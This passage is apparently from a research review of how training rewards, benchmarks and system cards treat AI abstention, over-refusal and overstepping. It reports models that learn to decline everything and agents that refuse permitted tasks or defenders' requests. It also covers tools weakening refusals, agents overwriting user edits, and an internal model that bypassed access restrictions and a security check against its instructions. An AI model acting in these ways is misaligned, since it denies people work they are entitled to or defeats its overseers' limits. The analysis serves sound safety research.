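The threshold explains much of the pattern. When declining earns −0.5, a random guess among four options does just as well, and neither model declined. Granite's accuracy before training was 47%, so declining everything starts to earn more than answering when the reward for declining is somewhere between −0.25 and 0. Its abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% over that range. Qwen's accuracy before training was 68%, slightly above the highest threshold tested, and it never collapsed. Jha and colleagues attribute Qwen's resilience to larger models being better calibrated, but its higher accuracy alone could account for it.

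The threshold does not explain another set of runs. Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to imitate "I don't know" on questions it had got wrong, then applied the same kind of reward. With rewards of 0 and 0.1, it declined only 7% and 5% of the medical questions, far fewer than the threshold would suggest. A model's behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning evidently matters, but it is unclear why the model ended up declining so rarely here, since imitation had made it decline often.

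They conclude that rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. That range includes the setting at which Granite answered nothing. Even Qwen's right answers fell to 48% at a reward of 0.3, from 65% for the untrained model with the same "I don't know" option. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's change from 0% to 100% abstention is too large to be due to chance.

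Training can also fail in the opposite direction. On open-ended mathematics problems, the original Granite model said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, and after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 it never did. GRPO can't reinforce a response the model almost never produces.

### Adjusting the reward to each question

KARL counters this drift by basing the reward for declining on what the model can currently do. The model makes eight attempts at each question. If at least one is right, declining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer; otherwise it earns +1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of only wrong answers and abstentions doesn't push the model towards declining. In the second stage, all the questions use the adaptive reward.

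On Natural Questions, the resulting models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than before training. Learning to decline still left them 14 and 11 points less accurate than models trained only to answer. The mix of rewards in the first stage also matters. Llama's accuracy fell to 36% when training used the adaptive reward alone from the start. When the first stage used the plain reward on every question, the model stopped declining altogether, and the second stage couldn't restore the behaviour.

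The test for whether a question is within reach is coarse. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has an 83% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, and the reward then treats declining as no better than a wrong answer. This may be reasonable for eliciting facts the model recalls unreliably, but an agent about to delete a calendar event shouldn't learn to try whenever one attempt in eight might succeed. Smaller groups cause the opposite error. With four attempts, the same question would count as out of reach 41% of the time, and Llama trained with groups of four declined 57% of questions and answered only 32% correctly.

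TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, also makes the reward for abstaining depend on difficulty. They first used an abstention reward of 1 − 2*p* in GRPO, where *p* is the share of attempted answers that are right. This changed the group's average reward and so weakened the signal for right answers to hard questions. Average accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with a fixed abstention reward of 0. TIAR instead calculates the usual advantages from rewards of +1, 0 and −1, then adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention.

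For example, if one attempt is right, three are wrong and four decline, each abstention's advantage rises from +0.38 to +0.88. If three are right and one is wrong, it falls from −0.38 to −0.88. The answers' advantages don't change.

When a group contains no right answer, KARL's first stage weakens that group's influence to avoid early collapse, whereas TIAR adds 1 to the advantage of every abstention in it. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, this raises each abstention's advantage from +1.73 to +2.73. TIAR makes no adjustment when every attempt declines, so it does nothing to reverse a complete collapse.

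Pan and colleagues nevertheless saw no collapse. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, measured by a score that combines catching unanswerable questions with avoiding needless abstentions. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Such a narrow majority of wins from a single training run is weak evidence of an improvement. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim the best scores in five of six categories, but in their main comparison TIAR leads outright in only one category with Llama and two with Qwen.

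The fixed +1, 0, −1 reward has also had successes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for GRPO, and according to Pan and colleagues, it reduced hallucinations by 19.1% and improved truthfulness. Pan and colleagues' own models trained with it didn't collapse either. Che and colleagues consider these results consistent with their theory. With λ = 1, the threshold is already 0.5, so GRPO's distortion doesn't change it, and carefully selected questions or retrieved documents may keep the average chance of success high enough that answering earns more reward than declining.

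Different training conditions may explain part of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. Both groups trained Llama-3.1-8B with eight attempts per question, batches of 64, the same learning rate and the same KL weight. But Pan and colleagues used 656 questions from another source and trained for 20 steps, while one pass through Gao and colleagues' 19,200 questions takes 300 steps. Either difference could determine whether the same reward leads to collapse.

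### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

*α* × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is the weight on being right. With *α* = 2, a right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 2.99 and a wrong one earns 0.19. The reward is highest on average when *c* equals the true chance of success. The developer applies the threshold only after training, for example by showing an answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.82.

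The gradient on the reported confidence is 2(*q* − *c*), which depends on how far the report is from the truth and doesn't vanish when the confidence is low. The reward for right answers is also necessary. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of success that reports its confidence honestly averages a reward of 0.79, but it would get 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Any *α* above 1 removes that incentive.

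In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage at the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run at 7 billion parameters reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

A separate linear predictor computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. The fix also needs automatic grading. If a grader gives credit for hedged answers, the stated confidence that earns the most reward no longer matches the true chance of being right.

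### What changes when the agent calls tools

An agent faces the same choice between acting and declining, and some tool-using agents have a discrete way to decline, such as MOSAIC's refusal function. But whether training also leads agents to decline everything depends on features that question answering lacks.

Long tasks could make the first condition easier to meet. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time finishes the whole task correctly about 60% of the time, if errors are independent. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 4, attempting the task loses 1 point on average. Rewarding individual steps would change that calculation and could provide a training signal even when the agent never finishes.

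Feedback from tools works against this drift. A calendar agent can call `list_events` and read the result before deciding whether to delete anything. The result may raise its chance of success or show that it should stop, which could help it separate easy requests from hard ones before it has learned to avoid both. An agent that declines at the start gets none of this information. A search tool can also let the model answer questions that it can't answer from memory. MASH, a method described by Gao and colleagues, trains models to search when they are unsure, then treats the decision to search as an abstention when no search is available.

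An agent can also hold back without declining, by asking the user, stopping partway or making only calls that change nothing. If the questions in the 100-question example were proposed calls, and the agent could ask for approval with a penalty of 0.1, asking would earn an average reward of 0.29, compared with 0 for declining and −2.36 for acting at once. This assumes that the user's answer always settles whether the call is right. The same incentive might then produce an agent that asks about everything, and a developer who tracked only refusals would miss it.

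The confidence-report repair would also need changes. Always acting during training is harmless when the action is answering a trivia question, but an agent that can delete things would have to practise on simulated accounts. The agent would also need to estimate its confidence again before each consequential call, because it can be sure of the right date for `list_events` and still pass the wrong meeting to `delete_event`.

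## What tests show about over-refusal and lost task completion

A model that has learned to decline everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only unsafe calls. A useful test also includes permitted tasks and a way to tell why an agent failed to finish one. The agent may have refused unnecessarily, lacked the ability, or run into something it was right to refuse.

### Four versions of the same task

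*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by using four versions of each task, all with the same tools and workflow. The versions independently vary whether the task looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to do it, as the calendar requests below illustrate.

| Version | Illustration | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted, looks routine | Clear the practice calendar so that new staff can start again | Complete it |
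| Permitted, looks risky | Wipe the practice calendar and leave no trace of what was on it | Complete it |
| Forbidden, looks routine | Tidy up the finance team's calendar, which the user has no right to edit | Leave the calendar alone |
| Forbidden, looks harmful | Destroy the finance team's calendar before the auditors see it | Refuse |

If an agent completes a task without alarming wording but fails the same task with it, the agent has the necessary skills and the wording is the likely cause. An agent that fails both versions probably can't do the task. The agent may not find out whether it has permission until it has started work, for example when it opens a calendar and sees who owns it.

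Yang and colleagues count a failure on a permitted task as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped, gave a useless reply or avoided a necessary step when it could still have finished the task safely. An ordinary mistake doesn't count unless the record shows that the agent misjudged safety or permission. Their main results, however, give the share of risky-looking permitted tasks that each agent completed, so they don't separate over-refusal from inability. The table gives these results for 1,000 sets of tasks. The last column is the share of routine-looking forbidden tasks on which the agent's tool calls carried at most a possible mild risk.

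| Model | Permitted, risky-looking tasks completed | Forbidden, routine-looking tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% | 91.2% |
| Grok-4.5 | 52.0% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| GLM-5 | 36.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% | 87.2% |
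| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% | 83.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 53.8% | 71.6% |

The overall scores help to separate over-refusal from inability. Yang and colleagues also report one completion score for all four versions, in which a safe refusal of a forbidden task counts as correct. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.3% on this measure. Even if it handled every forbidden task perfectly, it must have completed at least 81% of the routine-looking permitted tasks to reach that average, twice its rate on the risky-looking ones. SmolLM3-3B scored only 2.6% overall, so it can't have completed more than about 6% of the routine-looking permitted tasks. Its low figure in the table is mostly inability. (Both calculations assume that nearly every attempt received a valid score.)

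A comparison of two versions of Qwen3.8-27B supports the same conclusion. The "uncensored" version, altered to refuse less, completed 90.2% of the risky-looking tasks, 53 percentage points more than the ordinary one. Unless the alteration also added skill, the ordinary model could have done most of the tasks it failed. The alteration also made the model much more likely to do routine-looking work that it should have left alone.

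This trade-off is steeper for some models than for others. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 handled the same share of forbidden tasks safely, but Kimi K3 completed twice as many of the permitted ones. The cause is unknown. Yang and colleagues tested finished models, so they couldn't separate the effect of a safety reward from that of fine-tuning or other parts of training.

The tests isolated the effect of the software around a model. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking tasks inside Codex, a coding agent, and 36.6% inside OpenClaw, whose instructions push the model to keep using tools until the task is done. Its safety score on the forbidden tasks barely changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro became more cautious inside DeepSeek's own agent software, where its completion rate fell from 55.9% to 45.6% and its safety score rose from 83.6% to 94.3%. An agent's caution can therefore come from the surrounding software,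 which is worth checking before blaming the training reward.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to correct an agent's reasoning before each action, using training examples that included both unsafe plans and needless refusals. With this model attached, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking tasks, with no loss of safety on the routine-looking forbidden ones. A model without the fine-tuning raised completion to 46.7% but lowered safety to 87.6%, so the fine-tuning mattered. However, with the fine-tuned model, GPT-5.5's safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. This drop must have come from the three versions outside the last column of the table.

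All these figures come from a simulated environment and an automatic judge. Human helpfulness scores were within one point of the judge's in 91% of comparisons, but that is a loose standard on a scale from 0 to 3, where one point can turn a pass into a failure.

### Over-refusal in long conversations

Permission can also change while an agent works. An assistant may properly summarise an internal sales report, then be asked for individual customer records, and then be told that a manager has approved sending them to an outside address. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conversations like this, which average 14.7 turns. A second language model plays the user. When it plays an attacker, it adapts each message to the agent's last reply, for example by rewording a refused request.

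Asif and colleagues sort each conversation into one of five outcomes. If the action was permitted, the outcome is a safe completion or an over-refusal. Over-refusal includes imposing unsupported restrictions that seriously impair the task. If the action was forbidden, the outcome is a correct refusal or an unsafe completion. Conversations cut short by a tool failure or similar problem are classed as indeterminate. They classify conversations using the software's records of tool calls, permissions and changes, and turn to a model judge and human reviewers when those records are not enough.

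This scheme clearly separates over-refusal from justified refusal, but it classifies inability less clearly. An agent that attempts a permitted task and gets it wrong doesn't fit neatly into any of the five outcomes.

| Model | Over-refusal | Permitted tasks completed | Unsafe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 94% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 97% | 7% |
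| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 89% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12% | 88% | 8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 13% | 86% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 84% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 82% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% | 78% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27% | 74% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 69% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33% | 61% | 58% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fits the usual pattern of an over-cautious model. It made few unsafe completions but finished far fewer permitted tasks than Llama-3.3-70B, which was almost as safe. Most of the other models in the table don't fit this pattern. The four with the highest unsafe-completion rates also have the four highest over-refusal rates. They seem to be poor at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones. A harsher penalty wouldn't fix that, because it changes how sure a model must be before it acts without improving its judgment.

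Yang and colleagues conclude from their results that current safety training mostly makes models more cautious overall. The two studies tested almost entirely different models, so both descriptions could be right.

The BLINDSPOT figures need careful interpretation. Llama-3.3-70B's completion and over-refusal rates add up to 107%, so they can't be separate shares of the same set of tasks. Asif and colleagues also tested each model on permitted tasks that closely matched the attacks. The over-refusal rate on those tasks was exactly one percentage point lower for all thirteen models, which would be unlikely if the two rates were measured separately. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the cause of the differences between models is again unknown.

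GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completion was 5% when the conversation stopped after one turn and 22% at full length. A developer who relied on a one-turn test would think the agent was much safer than it is in full-length conversations.

### Refusals that disappear when tools are available

Chat tests can also mislead because a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured this by giving eight models the same harmful tasks from AgentHarm under several conditions. In the middle column below, the model could see the tools but was instructed to reply in ordinary text.

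| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

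The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Making tools available, without instructions to use them, accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but provided no tools had no consistent effect.

The models still recognised harmful requests when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could distinguish these requests from benign ones by looking at the models' internal activity, both in chat and with tools. But with tools, a request had to register as much more harmful before the model refused it. A language model judged the chat replies, while a program looked for specific tool calls, so part of the gap between the settings may come from measurement. Each model stayed the same throughout, so the immediate cause is the change in tools and instructions. Rodríguez and colleagues can't tell which stage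 of training left the models with this weakness.

*Behavior Beyond Text* used 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law. Its main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. That share was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral-7B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma-3-27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Qwen and Llama each refused roughly three quarters of requests in chat, so their chat refusal rates did not predict that Qwen would make many more unsafe calls.

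The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so wording and tool access changed together. The system prompt also affected the results. With a neutral system prompt, Gemma made unsafe calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 3% when the system prompt stressed safety. Qwen's rate fell from 63% to 39% with the same change, so it still made many unsafe calls.

Tools can weaken refusals even when the tools themselves are harmless. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. A harmful request might be a picture of someone picking a pocket, with a question about how to do it. The tools could zoom in, read text, label objects or run code on the picture. All eleven models refused harmful requests less often when they had these tools. The refusal rate fell by an average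 of 5.7 percentage points, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that the tool results bury the original request, and they show that failures rise with the number of tool calls. But the causation could also run the other way, because a model that is already going to help may call more tools. Their experiments are more informative. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the unchanged image made almost no difference (34.2% against 34.0%), so the process of calling tools seems to matter more than the results. The comparison isolates the effect of access to tools and the accompanying prompt, but doesn't test how a reward would change the models.

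### The case for a harsher penalty

Because refusals in chat don't reliably stop harmful tool calls, a developer may want to penalize those calls more heavily. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't show when the penalty has become too large.

Suppose an agent is asked to wipe a practice calendar, which is permitted, and to tidy a finance calendar, which is forbidden. The first request sounds alarming, so the agent thinks there is an 85% chance it is permitted. The second sounds routine, so the agent puts the chance at 95%. With a reward of 1 for a good call, a penalty of 4 for a bad one and 0 for declining, the agent acts whenever it is more than 80% sure, and it does both. Raising the penalty to 9 lifts the threshold to 90%, and the agent refuses the permitted request but still carries out the forbidden one. The penalty has to exceed 19 to stop the forbidden call, and the agent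 must then be more than 95% sure before making any call.

Command R 7B had the lowest failure rate in *Behavior Beyond Text* because it used tools less, not because it chose its calls better. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

An experiment in the same study had a similar result. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and strengthened it while the models had tools. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all the unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the benign ones. In Gemma, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 12% to 4% of prompts, but it also removed 82% of the benign calls. A gentler setting lowered Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without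 reducing benign ones. Because the experiment changed the models' activity directly, it doesn't predict what a reward would do, but it shows that a model can look safer because it makes fewer tool calls of every kind.

Adding an external check on an agent's calls can also reduce task completion. Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent, which writes a small program to block calls that break safety requirements. With GPT-5.5, safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks rose only from 99.5% to 99.9%, while completion of risky-looking permitted tasks fell from 28.7% to 18.2%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, safety rose by almost 8 percentage points and completion stayed about the same. Extra strictness seems most worthwhile when an agent still makes many unsafe calls.

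None of these tests varied a training reward. Evidence on the effects of training rewards comes from experiments such as MOSAIC, where refusals of benign requests rose in two models and fell in a third, and *Abstain-R1*, where false refusals depended heavily on the penalty for declining.

### Training on chat refusals

Fine-tuning a model on additional written refusals is a simpler alternative to a new reward. Nawal and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to tool calls. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 benign requests paired with normal answers. None of the examples involved a tool. They then gave each model a web address and either a harmful task or a request to summarise the page.

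| Model | Change in harmful requests that led to a call | Benign requests after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 points | Tool calls on 95% to 99% |
| Hermes-3-8B | −54.8 points | Tool calls on 95% to 99% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −61.5 points | Tool calls on 95% to 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fewer calls | Tool calls on 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Not comparable | Stopped calling the tool |
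| Qwen2.5-7B | Not comparable | Output broke down into repeated fragments of tool calls |

Fine-tuning caused these changes, and in three models the effect was close to what a developer would want, though many harmful calls remained. In the main tests, these three models had called the tool on 70%, 85% and 90% of harmful requests, so reductions of this size would leave about 51%, 30% and 28%. The same recipe made the other two models stop using the tool on benign requests altogether. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one training run per model, and they describe the experiment as a pilot. A different learning rate or mix of examples might have produced better results in those two models, or worse results in the other three.

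The benign test was also easy, because it measured only whether the model would fetch a page to summarise it, not whether the summary was good. Before the fine-tuning, Nawal and colleagues had tried a harder version that paired the same pages, often on alarming subjects, with protective or educational tasks such as fact-checking. Six of the seven models called the tool on at least 99.7% of these requests, whereas completion rates in AgentBoundary were low. Fetching a page changes nothing, while many AgentBoundary tasks require the agent to publish, delete or send something. The models may be more cautious when an action has consequences, although the two studies also used different models.

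Prompting had a weaker effect. Combining a safety warning with a more restrictive tool description reduced harmful calls by an average of 14.2 points across six models, but harmful calls rose slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

A model can also do harm without calling a tool. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly from memory. A reward that penalized only harmful tool calls would have given it a nearly perfect score.

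### Refusing people who defend computer systems

Most tests of over-refusal use requests that researchers or language models made up. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 2,390 real single requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The models replied only in chat and had no tools.

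The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. By task, the rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to incidents. The models refused no requests for help reading logs. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models.

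The 12.2% figure includes flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to use. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post for Scale AI, the company behind the study, Campbell (2026) calls all of the 12.2% outright refusals and adds that vague answers would push the figure higher. The paper's definition already includes vague answers, so the rate of outright refusal must be below 12.2% if any of the 291 cases were deflections or vague answers.

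Nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without words such as "exploit" or "payload", although Campbell and colleagues stress the role of vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained such words and 11.2% of the rest. Because the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, only about 5% of requests can have contained them. The paper's own analysis supports a broader explanation based on the request's overall meaning. Keywords and statements of permission predicted refusals barely better than chance, whereas a numerical summary of the whole request predicted them well. Requests with similar meanings also tended to get the same response.

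The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the usual term for defenders), but only 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues then rewrote refused requests to leave out the permission, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer a request it refused the first time. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack-related word and a statement of permission, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

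The study doesn't show why the models refused or separate the effects of rewards from those of other training. Campbell and colleagues argue that the problem would be worse for an autonomous agent, which may not rephrase a refused request as a person would, but their data can't test this. Agents may refuse less than chat models do, as the AgentHarm results suggest for harmful requests, or they may lose more work to each refusal because later steps depend on earlier ones.

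A developer can also make a model too cautious without any training. When researchers gave models false warnings, adding a system prompt that urged caution made one model go from rarely abstaining unnecessarily to doing so most of the time.

### The opposite error

Audits such as *Overeager Coding Agents* check whether agents take unapproved steps while completing legitimate tasks. Refusal rates do not measure this because the agent had no reason to refuse the request, and completion rates can count the attempt as a success. The audit therefore has to compare each action with what the user authorised, which developers' own evaluations of overstepping are also meant to do.

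An audit of a finished agent usually cannot establish why it took unapproved steps. The agent may have learned from a reward for completion that such steps carry no penalty, or it may have misread an instruction or the limits of its permission. To find out whether the reward was responsible, a developer would have to retrain the same agent with a penalty for unapproved steps, then count both those steps and the permitted tasks the agent no longer completes.

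## What developers report about overstepping and hesitant agents

Only the companies that build frontier agents could run that comparison on them. For new models, OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish system cards that give test results and sometimes a sentence or two about training. The cards show which kinds of overstepping and hesitation the companies look for. OpenAI's cards for its coding agent also describe part of the reward.

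### Asking before buying or sending

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, works in a remote web browser, runs code and can read a user's files and email. OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it trained the model to ask for confirmation before finalising any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The request gives the user a chance to catch the agent's mistakes and any actions that a malicious web page has planted. OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained this behaviour or what reward it used, if any.

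OpenAI reports recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asked for it. Operator is OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, and the version used here is based on the o3 model.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before any relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Asks before changing access permissions | 100.0% | – |
| Asks before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | – |
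| Asks before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | – |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers | 89.0% | 98% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. But recall counts only the times an agent fails to ask when it should, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI gives no matching figure for needless requests. That figure matters because the earlier calculation on penalties for asking showed that heavy penalties for bad calls and light ones for questions favour asking about almost everything.

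The agent may buy something once the user approves, but it should refuse some actions outright, such as transferring money between accounts. It refused such high-stakes tasks 9 percentage points less often than Operator did. It was also too cautious on BBQ, a test of social bias, where it lost marks largely by declining multiple-choice questions that it had enough information to answer. Those questions don't test whether it also stopped needlessly while using tools.

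For its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, OpenAI put the confirmation rules in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it trained the models to follow a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and any policy a developer supplies. OpenAI can therefore change these rules without retraining the models, and two products built on the same model can ask for confirmation at different points.

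The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on confirmations in general. The general score has stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 since GPT-5.2. OpenAI doesn't define these scores, so needless questions may not lower them, just as they wouldn't lower recall.

OpenAI has a test for needless questions, which an agent fails if it asks for permission when the task is clear and no policy requires it to ask. But OpenAI uses the test to measure how well a second model can detect this behaviour by reading the agent's reasoning, so the results it discusses don't show how often GPT-5.6 asks needlessly.

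### A reward for leaving the user's edits alone

OpenAI noticed that models for Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made to files they were working on. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert them.

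OpenAI doesn't say how large this reward is or how it combines with the reward for finishing the task. Suppose the two are added, with 1 point for finishing and a bonus *b* for leaving the edits in place.

| Outcome | Reward | With *b* = 0.5 | With *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes and keeps the edits | 1 + *b* | 1.5 | 3 |
| Finishes by reverting the edits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops and keeps the edits | *b* | 0.5 | 2 |

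Adding a bonus of *b* for keeping the edits is equivalent to subtracting *b* for reverting them, because the two schemes differ by the same amount on every attempt. With a bonus of 0.5, an agent that is sure to finish by reverting should try another way only if it has more than a 50% chance of working. With a bonus of 2, the agent should never revert, and stopping early still earns two thirds of the maximum. The same sentence in a system card could therefore describe a reward that still favors reverting in some cases or one under which giving up scores fairly well.

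OpenAI built a test to measure whether the training worked. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 on avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) described the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex and reported a score of 0.76.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the reward. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also has an updated underlying model, and its 5-point gain over its predecessor is about the same as the 4-point gain between the previous two models. A version of Codex-Max trained without the conflicting edits would have been a better comparison. The test also didn't measure whether the agent finished its work, so an agent that abandoned the task could have scored well.

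The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the same reward for the next model and also added an instruction, in the software around the agent, to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. Any improvement in that product could therefore come from the instruction.

OpenAI added task completion to its published results with GPT-5.6. It tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data even without those prompts. The table treats OpenAI's scores as shares of attempts. The last column is the difference between the other two.

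| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished correctly | Avoided overwriting but didn't finish correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% | 41% |

Half of GPT-5.5's safe attempts failed. OpenAI describes the tasks as challenging, so many of these failures probably came from a lack of ability, but it doesn't report how often a model stopped out of caution.

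OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. This means Sol overwrote data in 17% of attempts, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Sol therefore overwrote data about 40% more often, without completing a larger share of tasks properly. The cause could be the new training, the missing prompts or another difference between the models.

### When persistence becomes overstepping

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published eleven days after the GPT-5.6 system card, describes problems with a different model. OpenAI had designed this model to work alone for very long periods and was using it only internally. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

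In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark, spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, and published its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it.

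Chen and colleagues' training with failing tools encourages persistence, which is useful when a tool is merely broken. But a reward for finishing the task is the same whether the agent works around a fault or bypasses a limit it should respect. OpenAI doesn't claim that its reward caused the behaviour, and gives no details of the reward.

The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it also trained them to remember, and they then stayed within their instructions for longer. A heavier penalty for breaking a rule might have done little about this, because an agent that has forgotten a rule can break it however heavy the penalty is. The OpenClaw agent that purged a user's emails seems to have failed similarly.

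OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole record of an attempt, since a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. The replays are an imperfect test because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

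OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. It hasn't published the number of interruptions or the share that were unnecessary.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a milder form of the same problem. Before release, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 by having both models continue real coding sessions by its own staff from the same point. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and an automated monitor graded the final turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

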